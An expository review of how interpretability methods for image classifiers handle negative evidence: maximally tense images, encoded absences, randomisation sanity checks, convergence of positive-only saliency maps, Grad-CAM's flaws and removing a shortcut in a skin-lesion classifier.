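Researchers often identify what a unit detects by collecting the pictures that activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest activations account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, so this practice leaves out most of what a unit does. Researchers could study inhibition the same way, by collecting the pictures that give the unit its lowest input.

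Hamblin and colleagues object that ReLU makes the positive and negative extremes of a unit's input differ in their effects. An input of 50 affects the next layer much more than an input of 1, but inputs of −50 and −1 both have no effect. Training therefore does little to shape which images produce an input of −50, and those images may contain features that would never have activated the unit anyway.

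The first layer is an exception because a unit there computes a weighted sum of pixels. Among pictures of equal overall strength, that sum is highest for the picture that matches the weights and lowest for its negative. Later layers receive values that have passed through a ReLU and cannot be negative, so their inputs have no such negative and inhibition has to come from different features. Hamblin and colleagues found in an experiment that people could learn to predict a unit's most inhibiting pictures from its most exciting ones in the first layer, but not in later layers.

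### Maximally tense images

Hamblin and colleagues propose looking at pictures that strongly excite and strongly inhibit a feature at the same time, which they call maximally tense images. To find them, one can calculate two sums over an earlier layer:

E⁺ = Σ_i max(0, a_i·∂z/∂a_i) and E⁻ = Σ_i min(0, a_i·∂z/∂a_i).

Here a_i is the activation of unit i in the earlier layer and z is the feature's value before its ReLU. If the earlier layer is the one directly below, each term is a weight times an activation. The table shows four invented pictures for a feature without a bias.

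| Picture | E⁺ | E⁻ | Output | Output without negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly affects the feature | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Mostly exciting | 5 | −0.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Mostly inhibiting | 0.2 | −5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Tense | 5 | −6 | 0 | 5 |

A search for the lowest total would select the mostly inhibiting picture, whose total is −4.8, but the negative weights change the output for that picture by only 0.2. They change the output for the tense picture by 5, although its total is only −1. Hamblin and colleagues therefore look for the function of negative weights in tense images.

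One of their examples is a curve detector in InceptionV1. *Curve Detectors* describes these units as responding to curves of a preferred orientation, whatever their brightness, texture or colour, and as active at only about 10 per cent of positions in a picture. *Curve Circuits* (2021) worked out from the network's weights how they do this and built artificial units that respond in much the same way. Tension could arise here because the bottom of a U and the top of an upside-down U both contain a short horizontal line. A detector for the first shape must avoid responding to the second, and inhibition from curves that bend the wrong way would help it do so.

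The split also works when inhibition has silenced a unit completely, a case where most signed maps failed. Because z is the value before the ReLU, its gradient doesn't vanish when the feature is off. The split still doesn't capture inhibition at silenced units between the earlier layer and the feature.

Hamblin and colleagues add two visualisation techniques. One splits a picture into excitatory and inhibitory components and shows each as an image. The other, the attribution atlas, arranges many pictures to show the different ways they excite or inhibit a feature. Both techniques depend on the sums accurately reflecting the output, which is plausible at the hidden layers where the total tracked the logit almost perfectly, but much less plausible at the pixels.

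### When features share units

A tense pattern doesn't always mean that a picture contains one thing that excites the feature and another that inhibits it. Networks may represent more features than a layer has units, so features have to share units. This is called superposition. For example, feature X might activate unit a, feature Z might activate unit b, and feature Y might activate both. The next layer can then detect X with ReLU(a − b).

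| Picture contains | a | b | Detector for X | Detector without its negative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For a picture containing only Y, the X detector has a positive sum of 1 and a negative sum of −1, which is the pattern of a tense image. The excitation comes from a unit that Y shares with X, and the negative weight cancels it. A researcher who searched the picture would find no part that looks like X or rules it out.

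Hamblin and colleagues warn that interfering features produce the same pattern of attributions as maximally tense images. The negative weight in the example is still needed, since the detector would confuse Y with X without it. But its function is to keep the network's own code readable, and we can't tell from the attribution pattern alone which kind of inhibition is present.

Superposition seems to affect even well-studied units. *Curve Detectors* described InceptionV1's curve units as together covering all orientations, but *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found curve detectors for orientations that no single unit covered. It recovered them using sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's activity as a larger set of rarely active features.

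### Features that count by being absent

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, approach inhibition from the opposite direction, by asking which missing features help a unit to activate. They say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to a picture lowers the unit's activation:

f(picture with the concept) < f(same picture without it).

One example is a classifier that recognises an Irish setter partly by the absence of other breeds' snouts. A unit that activates when a concept is missing needs a negative weight from a detector of that concept and a source of positive input. The positive input can come from another feature, an average over the previous layer or a bias.

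With invented numbers, let the setter score be

s = 4a − 3b,

where a measures a reddish coat and b a spaniel's snout. A setter with a = 1 and b = 0 scores 4, and gradient × input gives (4, 0). A reddish spaniel with a = 1 and b = 1 scores 1, and gradient × input gives (4, −3). The −3 is what lets the network tell the two dogs apart, but it appears only when someone explains the setter score on the picture of the spaniel. Hesse and colleagues call this non-target attribution. It differs from contrasting classes on one image because it keeps the class and changes the picture.

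A defender of ordinary maps could reply that the zero for b is correct. The setter's picture would score 4 with or without the negative weight, so the weight explains why spaniels score low, not why this setter scores high. But the contribution of the missing snout depends on the baseline. It is zero if b is 0 in the baseline, but if the baseline is the average picture, where b might be 0.2, it is (0 − 0.2)·(−3) = +0.6. A map of one image could therefore show an absence as positive evidence if its baseline contained the missing concept. With real photographs, it would be hard to say which pixels should get the credit, since the snout could have been almost anywhere.

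Hesse and colleagues first demonstrated the problem in a small network modelled on motion detection in flies. One output subtracts right-to-left motion from left-to-right motion, so it encodes both the presence of left-to-right motion and the absence of right-to-left motion. Integrated Gradients marked only the left-to-right motion when the sequence contained nothing else. When the sequence contained motion in both directions, it also gave negative values to the right-to-left motion.

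They had built that network by hand, so they next trained one to decide whether a 32 × 32 pixel picture contained a green pixel. Every picture had 8 to 12 pixels of other colours, and half of the 20,000 training pictures also had one green pixel. The network had two layers with two channels each and no biases. After training, the output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from a channel that responded to red and blue, and a negative weight from a channel that responded to green.

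For pictures without a green pixel, the map of that output marked the red and blue pixels as positive evidence, although their number does not indicate the class. It could not mark anything in the green channel, because that channel matched the black baseline everywhere. When Hesse and colleagues explained the same output on pictures with a green pixel, that pixel received a negative value. They also tried a counterfactual method, which looks for the region whose replacement changes the prediction. It found the green pixel but couldn't show whether the network used its presence, its absence or both.

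This is a clear example of a learned absence, though a favourable one. Training did not always succeed, so Hesse and colleagues reported the best network from five runs. Red pixels, which carry no information about the class, also inhibited the other output. So a feature can inhibit an output even when the inhibition does not help the network do its task.

### Pasting inhibiting patches into photographs

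Non-target attribution takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. Explaining all 1,000 ImageNet classes on each of the 50,000 validation pictures would require 50 million maps. Hesse and colleagues therefore add a second tool, feature visualisation by minimisation, which finds the input that gives a unit its lowest value before the activation function. For ImageNet networks, they searched the validation pictures for patches that produce these low values.

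They then tested whether these patches suppress a channel in pictures that would normally activate it. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 pictures with the highest average activation and pasted a 48 × 48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. The patch was random, one of the most activating, or one of the eight least activating. The table gives the average activation over all channels.

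| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

On VGG19 and ResNet-50, random patches had little effect, while the least activating patches removed most of the activation. The experiment also partly answers the objection to strongly inhibiting pictures, because pasting one of the least activating patches into a strongly exciting picture makes an artificial tense image, in which the inhibition has excitation to act against.

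The transformer's figures are harder to interpret. Its class token, from which it predicts the class, hardly changed in response to the patches. Hesse and colleagues therefore measured the lowest activation among all the tokens to capture the strongest local suppression. Even a random patch lowered this value by 0.04, while the least activating patches lowered it by 0.10. Suppression that barely affects the class token may not matter much for the prediction.

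They also compared their patches with an earlier method by Mu and Andreas, which describes units with logical formulas that can include "not". Patches showing the "not" concepts lowered VGG19's activation only from 2.53 to 2.51 relative to random patches on the same channels, and left ResNet-50's at 0.15. This is because the earlier method looks for concepts that don't overlap with a unit's activity. A dog detector may be inactive on a picture of a car because nothing there activates it, and adding a car to a picture of a dog then has no effect.

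### Do the patches show what the network uses?

Hesse and colleagues chose the patches for their low activation, so it is not very surprising that they lower activation. But the test also shows that the effect carries over to other pictures, and the controls suggest that it isn't an artifact of the settings. With smaller patches of 32 pixels, VGG19's average was 2.84 for random patches and 2.14 for the least activating ones. With 64 pixels, the averages were 2.41 and −0.38. Using the top 50 or 200 pictures instead of 100 gave the same pattern.

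The least activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in the transformer. Hesse and colleagues take this as evidence that encoded absences are a systematic property of image classifiers. But their definition is easy to satisfy, because it counts any family of patterns that lowers a unit's activation as a concept, whether or not a human viewer would see what the patterns have in common. Almost any unit with negative weights will have some such patterns, so the counts show that nearly every channel can be inhibited, but not that the network relies on this inhibition.

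There is another problem with the average of −0.38. A ReLU never outputs negative values, so Hesse and colleagues must have measured VGG19's channels before the ReLU, and the network never passes on the negative values they measured. In an extreme case, a channel has the value 3 at 100 positions, and a patch lowers five of them to −38. The average then falls from 3 to 0.95 before the ReLU, but only to 2.85 after it. A patch of 48 pixels covers about 5 per cent of a standard 224-pixel picture. Deep units respond to a larger area than that, so the real loss is probably less extreme, but part of the fall in the table may not affect later layers.

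Testing predictions avoids this problem, because a prediction depends only on what passes the ReLU. For every validation image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues found the most important channel and pasted the eight patches that activate it least along the image's border. This changed the prediction in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for random patches.

Most of that difference probably doesn't come from inhibition. A patch that suppresses a border collie channel may show another animal and raise that animal's score. Hesse and colleagues therefore repeated the test while preventing any unit's activation from rising above its original value. The least activating patches then changed 8.2 per cent of predictions, compared with 3.5 per cent for random patches. This is the best evidence in the paper that inhibition affects a pretrained classifier's decisions,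 though the effect is modest. It may be an underestimate, because the patches came from a single channel per picture and the restriction rules out indirect effects, in which suppressing one unit lets another become more active.

It is less certain what the patches depict. Hesse and colleagues show three ResNet-50 channels that seem to combine the presence of one animal with the absence of related ones, such as a border collie and a Leonberger, another dog breed. The same ResNet-50 assigned at least one inhibiting patch from each channel to a related class ("eft", "German shepherd" and "squirrel monkey"). Hesse and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to happen by chance among so many classes. However, they hand-picked three of the eight patches found for each channel, and the two full sets they show contain several different concepts.

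They acknowledge that a concept may correspond to a direction across many units, and extend their definition to such directions. They think sharing would lengthen a channel's description without undermining their conclusions. The example with features X, Y and Z suggests that sharing can do more harm than that. Z has the lowest value of a − b, so minimisation would select it. Adding Z to a picture of X lowers the detector's output from 1 to 0, which meets the definition of an encoded absence. Adding Y leaves the output at 1, because a becomes 2 and b becomes 1. Yet the negative weight is there to stop false responses to Y, and the detector would stay off for Z alone even without that weight. The patch test would correctly show that Z suppresses the detector, but a researcher who inferred that the network recognises X by the absence of Z would be wrong about the weight's purpose.

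Hesse and colleagues concede that pasted patches are also unnatural. They used random patches with similar edges to control for the damage that any patch does to a picture. In two tasks, they also compared pasting with adding the concept through the procedure used to create the dataset. In the green-pixel task, the output for "no green pixel" fell from 0.22 to −0.11 with both methods. In a task with skin lesions, the relevant output fell from −0.06 to −0.73 with the dataset's procedure and to −0.98 with pasting, so pasting somewhat exaggerated a real effect. Both tasks are weak evidence about ImageNet, where nobody can add a Leonberger's features to a border collie without changing the rest of the picture.

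Negative attributions also have background noise. In the skin-lesion task, the average negative attribution rose from 927 to 1,469 when the inhibiting concept was added. On ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues made non-target attribution practical by using only ten pictures per channel, the sources of its least activating patches. These pictures gave an average negative attribution of 178, compared with 112 for random pictures. The increase is as expected, but most of the negative attribution would have been there anyway, so a blue region in a single map is weak evidence of an encoded absence.

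### Removing a shortcut that works by absence

The skin-lesion task tests whether looking for absences has practical value. In ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, benign lesions often appear beside colourful patches, and a network can learn to use the patches instead of the lesion. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this bias by adding an artificial patch to every benign training picture and to no malignant one. A network can then use a patch as evidence for "benign", or the lack of one as evidence for "malignant".

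An existing remedy adds a penalty to the training loss for any attribution to the patch in the map of the correct class. Since only benign pictures contained patches, this penalised only the "benign" output. Hesse and colleagues extended the penalty to the "malignant" output on the same pictures:

loss = classification loss + λ·(|A_benign| + |A_malignant|),

where each |A| is the average size of the attribution inside the patch and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the average accuracy over the two classes in three versions of the test set. In the reversed version, the malignant lesions had patches and the benign ones did not.

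| Training | Same bias as in training | No patches | Reversed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Penalty on "benign" only | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Penalty on both outputs | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

The first penalty greatly reduced the bias, but much of the patch's lowering effect on the "malignant" output remained. As a result, the network recognised only 17 per cent of malignant lesions under the reversed bias. Penalising both outputs raised this to 43 per cent. Penalising both was also better when only half of the training pictures followed the bias, with 0.64 against 0.46 on the reversed test. The advantage was smaller with a vision transformer, at 0.60 against 0.56.

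On pictures without patches, the network trained with both penalties was as accurate as one trained on unbiased pictures, at 0.81, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that the penalties largely removed the bias. The network did worse on the reversed test, where its accuracy of 0.59 was not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and it still missed more than half of the malignant lesions that had a patch. The researchers did not report how the network trained on unbiased pictures did on this test, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the bias and how much from the disturbance of adding a patch.

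The experiment also gives some support to comparing classes on the same image. With only two classes, explaining "malignant" on a benign image is the same calculation as mapping the rival class, and a map of the difference between the two outputs would also have marked the patch. Searching other images becomes necessary when the inhibiting feature is missing from the image being explained, as it was from the malignant training images.

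A network may still depend on the patch even when little of the attribution falls inside it. On the reversed test, the share of attribution inside the patches fell from 47 per cent without penalties to 8 per cent after training with both, yet the network still classified most malignant lesions with a patch as benign.

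## Do positive-only maps depend on the model and the class?

A map that explains a classifier should change when the classifier's weights change. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" should also differ from the map for "dog". Several of the best-known positive-only maps barely differ between classes and respond only partly to changes in the weights, so discarding negative values removes more than clutter. The amount of damage depends on where in the calculation the values are discarded.

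### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made maps for a trained network before and after replacing some of its weights with random numbers. They started with the last layer and worked back towards the input until all the layers were random. In a second version, they randomised each layer separately and left the others trained. They used Inception v3 and small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

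Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change at any stage. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced part of this result to a bug that kept both methods' maps identical when early layers were randomised. In their own test, randomising the last layer still did not change guided backpropagation maps. That layer computes the logits, so a map that doesn't depend on it can't explain why one logit is higher than another.

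Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels of more than 95 per cent of the training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of each digit, much as it would for a network that had learned to recognise digits.

With Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still recognisable in the maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, and the rank correlation between the old and new absolute values stayed high. But the rank correlation between the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so on a digit with a black background the product is zero at every background pixel, and the digit's shape appears even when the gradients are random. Much of the information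 about the model in such maps is in the signs, and taking absolute values removes it.

Later tests gave mostly the same results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomisation changed the maps from every method that left the gradients unmodified, and also those from DeepLIFT.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image in a simple random network. The network has one layer of convolutional filters, a ReLU, and a final layer that produces the logits. For a patch y of the picture, the map adds up

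Σ_i h(v_i)·w_i, over all filters i with w_i·y > 0,

where w_i is a filter and v_i is the weight that connects it to the logit. The ordinary gradient uses h(v) = v, and guided backpropagation uses h(v) = max(0, v).

Suppose four filters respond to the patch y = (1, 0). Two of them are (1, 1) and two are (1, −1), and each pair has one output weight of 1 and one of −1. The ordinary gradient is (0, 0) because the filters in each pair cancel. Guided backpropagation drops the negative output weights, which leaves (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), or twice the patch. For a second class with the signs of all four output weights reversed, guided backpropagation gives (2, 0) again.

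The same thing happens with many random filters. Those that respond to a patch point, on average, in the direction of the patch. Positive and negative output weights are equally common, so in the ordinary gradient they cancel to noise. Without the negative weights, nothing cancels, and the map returns the pattern of each patch for every class. (It returns the pattern but not the contrast, so the recovery is only approximate.)

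The proof works only if there are enough filters to average over. For filters that cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1. A fully connected network, in which every unit receives the whole picture, would need far more units. Nie and colleagues got only noise from such a network with 4,096 hidden units. Even with 70,000 units and a picture reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the resulting image was worse than the one from 64 convolutional filters.

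Deconvolution leaves out the condition w_i·y > 0, so it produces noise in this simple network. Adding max-pooling largely restores the condition, and the picture reappears.

Training changes these maps, but not in a way that helps explain the class. The trained filters of VGG-16 block patches without edges, so guided backpropagation recovers only part of the picture. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers and randomised the fully connected layers after them, the map stayed almost the same. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby. The gradient map changed greatly, while the guided backpropagation and deconvolution maps hardly changed.

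This probably explains why guided backpropagation beat the plain gradient at locating objects but not at fidelity in Kim and colleagues' tests. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a method that redraws the patches with strong features will usually highlight that object.

### How non-negative layers erase the class

The z⁺ rule fails for a different reason. It passes relevance back through one matrix per layer, and no entry in these matrices is negative. Suppose each layer has two units and the matrix is always

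M = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

Dividing M by 3 would make its entries shares that sum to one, as in the z⁺ rule, without changing any direction. Suppose class A starts with all its relevance on the first unit and class B starts with all its relevance on the second.

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 4/5 = 0.800 |
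| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 40/41 = 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 364/365 = 0.997 |

The two classes start at right angles, and after three layers their maps are practically the same. VGG-16 has sixteen layers with weights.

Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens for any sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit, provided the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The columns of the first matrix form a cone. Each further matrix combines those columns with non-negative weights, so the new columns stay inside the cone. The cone narrows at each step until only one direction is left. After that, the choice of class can change only the overall scale of the map, not its pattern, and software usually removes the difference in scale by rescaling maps before displaying them.

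Negative entries can prevent this, but they don't always. With [[2, −1], [1, 2]], the vectors for the two classes stay at right angles through any number of layers. But with [[2, −1], [−1, 2]], their cosine is −0.8, −0.976 and −0.997 after one, two and three layers, so the maps become nearly negatives of each other.

Convergence is slower in convolutional layers because each one mixes only neighbouring positions. A 1 × 1 convolution doesn't mix positions, so relevance converges only within each position. However, the last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 work on a grid of 7 × 7 positions, so a few 3 × 3 convolutions can mix most of the grid.

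To measure convergence in real networks, Sixt and colleagues sent pairs of random vectors back from the last layer and recorded the cosine between them at each layer. They used 200 images on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network for CIFAR-10. Nearly all the methods with modified backward rules, including guided backpropagation, deconvolution and the z⁺ rule, reached a cosine of at least 0.99. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the version of relevance propagation that equals gradient × input.

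The αβ rule also converged at its usual setting of α = 2 and β = 1, although it keeps negative relevance. It converged less on VGG-16 with α = 5 and β = 4. Large enough values of α and β prevented convergence, but the resulting maps were rather noisy.

In the most informative experiment, Sixt and colleagues modified DeepLIFT. The original method keeps positive and negative relevance apart but lets each affect the other, so negative relevance that passes through a negative weight becomes positive. They removed this exchange by sending positive relevance only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones, and the modified method converged. A map therefore has to do more than record negative evidence separately; it has to let positive and negative relevance cancel or turn into each other during the backward pass.

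These results also challenge Gu and colleagues, who argued that ReLU units and pooling layers make class maps nearly identical. Sixt and colleagues reply that subtracting a map of the other classes does not remove the convergence. In the example above, the maps after three layers, rescaled to sum to one, are (0.519, 0.481) and (0.481, 0.519), so they differ by only 0.037 at each unit. The signs of the difference are still correct here, but the contrastive map consists entirely of this small difference.

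Sixt and colleagues accept that the fault is tolerable in some uses, such as the Alzheimer's scans of Böhle and colleagues, where local features are enough to predict the disease and the images contain little conflicting evidence. On such scans, a β = 0 map can mark damaged tissue correctly even if the map hardly depends on the final layers.

### The same methods with and without the positive-only step

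Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM differ in many ways besides their treatment of signs. In *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) therefore compared several methods with close variants that treat signs differently. They used VGG-16 and photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007.

For each image, they correlated the maps for the highest- and lowest-scoring classes. They also ran the pointing game on images that contain several classes. The normal version tests each object with the map for its own class, while the restricted version uses the top-scoring class's map for every object. Accuracy should therefore fall sharply in the restricted version if the maps differ by class. The table shows pointing accuracy in per cent.

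| Method | Correlation between classes | Pointing game, own class's map | Pointing game, top class's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.44 | 52.7 | 45.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Relevance propagation, both signs | 0.59 | 51.1 | 44.2 |
| z⁺ rule | 0.99 | 50.6 | 50.0 |
| Rectified Gradients, changed to pass both signs | 0.72 | 59.5 | 53.8 |
| Rectified Gradients | 0.99 | 51.2 | 50.0 |
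| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 74.1 | 48.9 |
| Grad-CAM with absolute values before the sum | 0.69 | 60.4 | 58.1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.37 | 66.2 | 54.1 |

All three methods that pass back only positive signals produced almost the same map for both classes. Guided backpropagation lost only 1.2 points in the restricted game, so its maps for different classes nearly always pointed to the same place.

Grad-CAM clamps only once, after adding up the channels. Its maps for the two classes were practically uncorrelated, and using the wrong class's map lowered its score by 25.2 points. When Khakzar and colleagues took absolute values before adding up the channels, the correlation rose to 0.69 and the drop shrank to 2.3 points. At four earlier blocks of the network, this version's correlation was between 0.94 and 0.99.

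Neither Grad-CAM variant isolates the effect of deleting negative values. The variant that takes absolute values keeps the size of a negative contribution, so it doesn't test deletion. Grad-CAM++ does delete negative derivatives, and its result lies between the other two, but it also weights positions differently. In addition, the lowest-scoring class is probably not in the picture, so Grad-CAM's final ReLU may blank most of that map and lower the correlation by itself. The pointing game avoids this problem by using only classes that are present, and it ranks Grad-CAM and its two variants in the same order.

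Keeping both signs also had limited benefit. The gradient maps still had a correlation of 0.44 and lost only 7.6 points in the restricted game. Khakzar and colleagues found that these maps, too, looked insensitive to the class in many pictures.

### Grad-CAM and the part of the picture a network cannot use

Grad-CAM has a separate fault that has little to do with signs. It averages each channel's gradient over all positions and uses that average as the weight everywhere. Suppose a channel has the value 3 at the top of the picture and 4 at the bottom, and the score is twice the value at the top. The gradients are 2 and 0, so their average is 1, and Grad-CAM shows 3 at the top and 4 at the bottom. The map is brightest at the bottom, which has no effect on the score. HiResCAM, which multiplies the value at each position by its own gradient, gives 6 and 0. *There and Back Again* (2020) attributes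 Grad-CAM's meaningless maps at earlier layers to the same averaging, because it removes the differences between positions that carry information about the class.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, prove a general version. Their network has a convolutional layer with V filters, a ReLU, max-pooling and one linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the picture to zero, so that half has practically no effect on the output. All other weights are random, with mean zero and standard deviation τ. If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at each position is at least

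(V − 20)/√V · √(h′w′/(16π)) · τ²/(hw) · ‖m‖,

where h × w is the size of the channel maps, h′ × w′ is their size after pooling, and ‖m‖ is the length of the image patch m at that position, treated as a list of pixel values. The bound is above zero wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the masked half.

This theorem depends partly on the final ReLU. In a random network with one linear layer, each channel's averaged gradient is as likely to be negative as positive, so the total at a masked position averages zero before the ReLU. The ReLU sets negative totals to zero, which makes the average positive. A signed version of Grad-CAM would also mark the masked half, sometimes as support and sometimes as opposition. The gradient averaging therefore puts false values there, and the ReLU leaves only the positive ones visible, so they all look like evidence for the class.

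Random networks are of limited interest, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a modified VGG-16 on ImageNet. They removed its last pooling layer and permanently set to zero the weights that connect the lower 9 of 14 rows of the final channel maps to the next layer. Earlier convolutions carry some information upwards, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24 per cent of the image, have no influence at all on the output. The network's top prediction was correct for 66.5 per cent of validation images, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same network without the zeroed weights.

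They then built two sets of 100 pictures, each with one animal above the strip and another of the same class in it. For STACK-MIX, they joined parts of two ImageNet photographs. For STACK-GEN, they had an image generator, DALL·E 3, draw one animal stacked on another. The table shows how much of each method's map lay in the strip, measured as the square root of the sum of squared values in the strip, divided by the same quantity for the whole map and multiplied by 100. A uniform map would score about 49.

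| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Because the measure uses squares, Grad-CAM's 22.7 corresponds to about 5 per cent of the map's squared values. That is modest, but the correct figure is zero. The pictures were also a hard test, because the strip contained an animal of the predicted class, which is likely to activate the channels that the class depends on.

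HiResCAM also ends with a ReLU, so the ReLU alone cannot explain the values in the strip. Discarding negative channel weights doesn't explain the ranking either. Grad-CAM++ did worse than Grad-CAM, but Score-CAM, whose channel weights are all positive, did slightly better. The seven failing methods all use a single weight per channel.

HiResCAM makes the opposite error. Its map was blank over the lower 61 per cent of the image, but only the lowest 24 per cent had no influence, so a reader who took the blank area to be irrelevant would be wrong about more than a third of the image.

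Grad-CAM passes the tests of Adebayo and colleagues, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues note in the 2025 extended abstract of their paper. A map can therefore change when the network's weights are randomized and still mark pixels that the network does not use.

### Flaws in the randomisation tests

The randomisation tests have critics, some of whom helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that guided backpropagation does badly on these tests but beats the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients when researchers blur the highest-scoring regions and measure the fall in the class probability.

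They first object to how researchers compare maps. A common measure, structural similarity, depends on how the values in matching patches vary together. Random noise doesn't vary together with anything, so a method that produced new noise each time would get almost the best possible score on the test. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their success.

They also argue that a faithful map should stay largely the same under some randomisation. When they randomised one convolutional layer near the output of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits stayed strongly correlated with their old values. The network's skip connections carry signals past the random layer, so the output changed little, and there was no reason to expect the maps to change much either.

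Even without skip connections, strong activations tend to stay important. For example, two groups of units might have equal size and random weights, but activations five times as large in one group as in the other. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it only about 6 per cent of the time. A faithful map should therefore keep marking the regions with strong activations after the layers above become random.

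They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but that nobody should use it to rank methods that pass. This seems right, but it doesn't weaken the evidence against guided backpropagation or the z⁺ rule, because Khakzar and colleagues found correlations of 0.99 between maps for different classes in a trained network that they had not randomised. Noise can't explain this similarity, since it could only make the maps look more different than they should. The good results in the blurring test are also consistent with maps that ignore the class, since a map of the only large object in a picture can do well without depending on the class.

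The test result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects and trained one network to recognise the digit and another the shape. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation marked the object that determined the label, and both passed this version of the test. This fits what Nie and colleagues found, because training determines which patches the convolutional layers let through. Guided backpropagation maps probably differ between two networks that learned different features, but not between two classes that share convolutional layers.

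Setting values to zero is not always harmful. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), gradient × input and relevance propagation passed the sanity checks after a change that makes the labels compete and sets irrelevant features to zero. The competition uses the gradients of all the logits, so which values become zero depends partly on the class.

### Which steps fail, and what remains to be tested

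For convolutional networks, the evidence is strongly against using positive-only rules that act at every layer of the backward pass, such as guided backpropagation, deconvolution, Rectified Gradients and the z⁺ rule, to explain why a network preferred one class to another. Removing signs before adding up the channels, as Grad-CAM++ does, makes the map depend less on the class but does not eliminate that dependence. Applying a single ReLU after a signed sum, as Grad-CAM does, is much less harmful. Grad-CAM also highlights pixels the network did not use, but mainly because it averages the gradients.

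These experiments don't show how many layers must be clamped before the map stops depending on the class. A direct test would apply one rule to one trained network and clamp the signal at the last layer only, then at the last two, and so on. Images with two labelled objects would show at what depth the maps for the two classes become indistinguishable. For Grad-CAM, the masked VGG-16 allows a cleaner comparison of averaged and position-specific gradients, each with and without the final ReLU. If averaging causes the false positive values in the strip, removing the ReLU should add negative values there but leave the false positive ones in place.

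Transformers have to be tested separately. In the chain of matrices that Sixt and colleagues studied, the z⁺ matrices are the same for every class, and only the starting vector differs. The method of Chefer and colleagues also multiplies non-negative tables across the layers, but it weights each table by the gradients of the target class. The tables for "cat" and "dog" can therefore differ at every layer, so the theorem does not imply that the two maps will agree.

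*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that one transformer's maps changed greatly after randomisation. But those maps are built into the model's design, so the result is weak evidence about clamping. A better experiment would use a pretrained vision transformer and pictures with two known objects, and compute the maps of Chefer and colleagues in three versions: with the clamp in each attention head, with the clamp after averaging the heads, and with no clamp. If the cosine similarity between the two classes' maps rises towards 1 only in the clamped versions, then the clamp is what makes them similar.

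## Does a pixel's sign predict what removing it does?

If negative values in a map are real counter-evidence, removing those pixels should raise the target's score. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (2024) interprets negative attributions this way. But negative values could also be mostly noise. Hesse and colleagues warn that gradients in deep networks can be so irregular that a negative value alone does not prove inhibition. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) traces this noise to gradients close to zero. A tiny change in the image can flip the sign of such a gradient, but the sign of the finished attribution, added up over many steps, is still meaningful.

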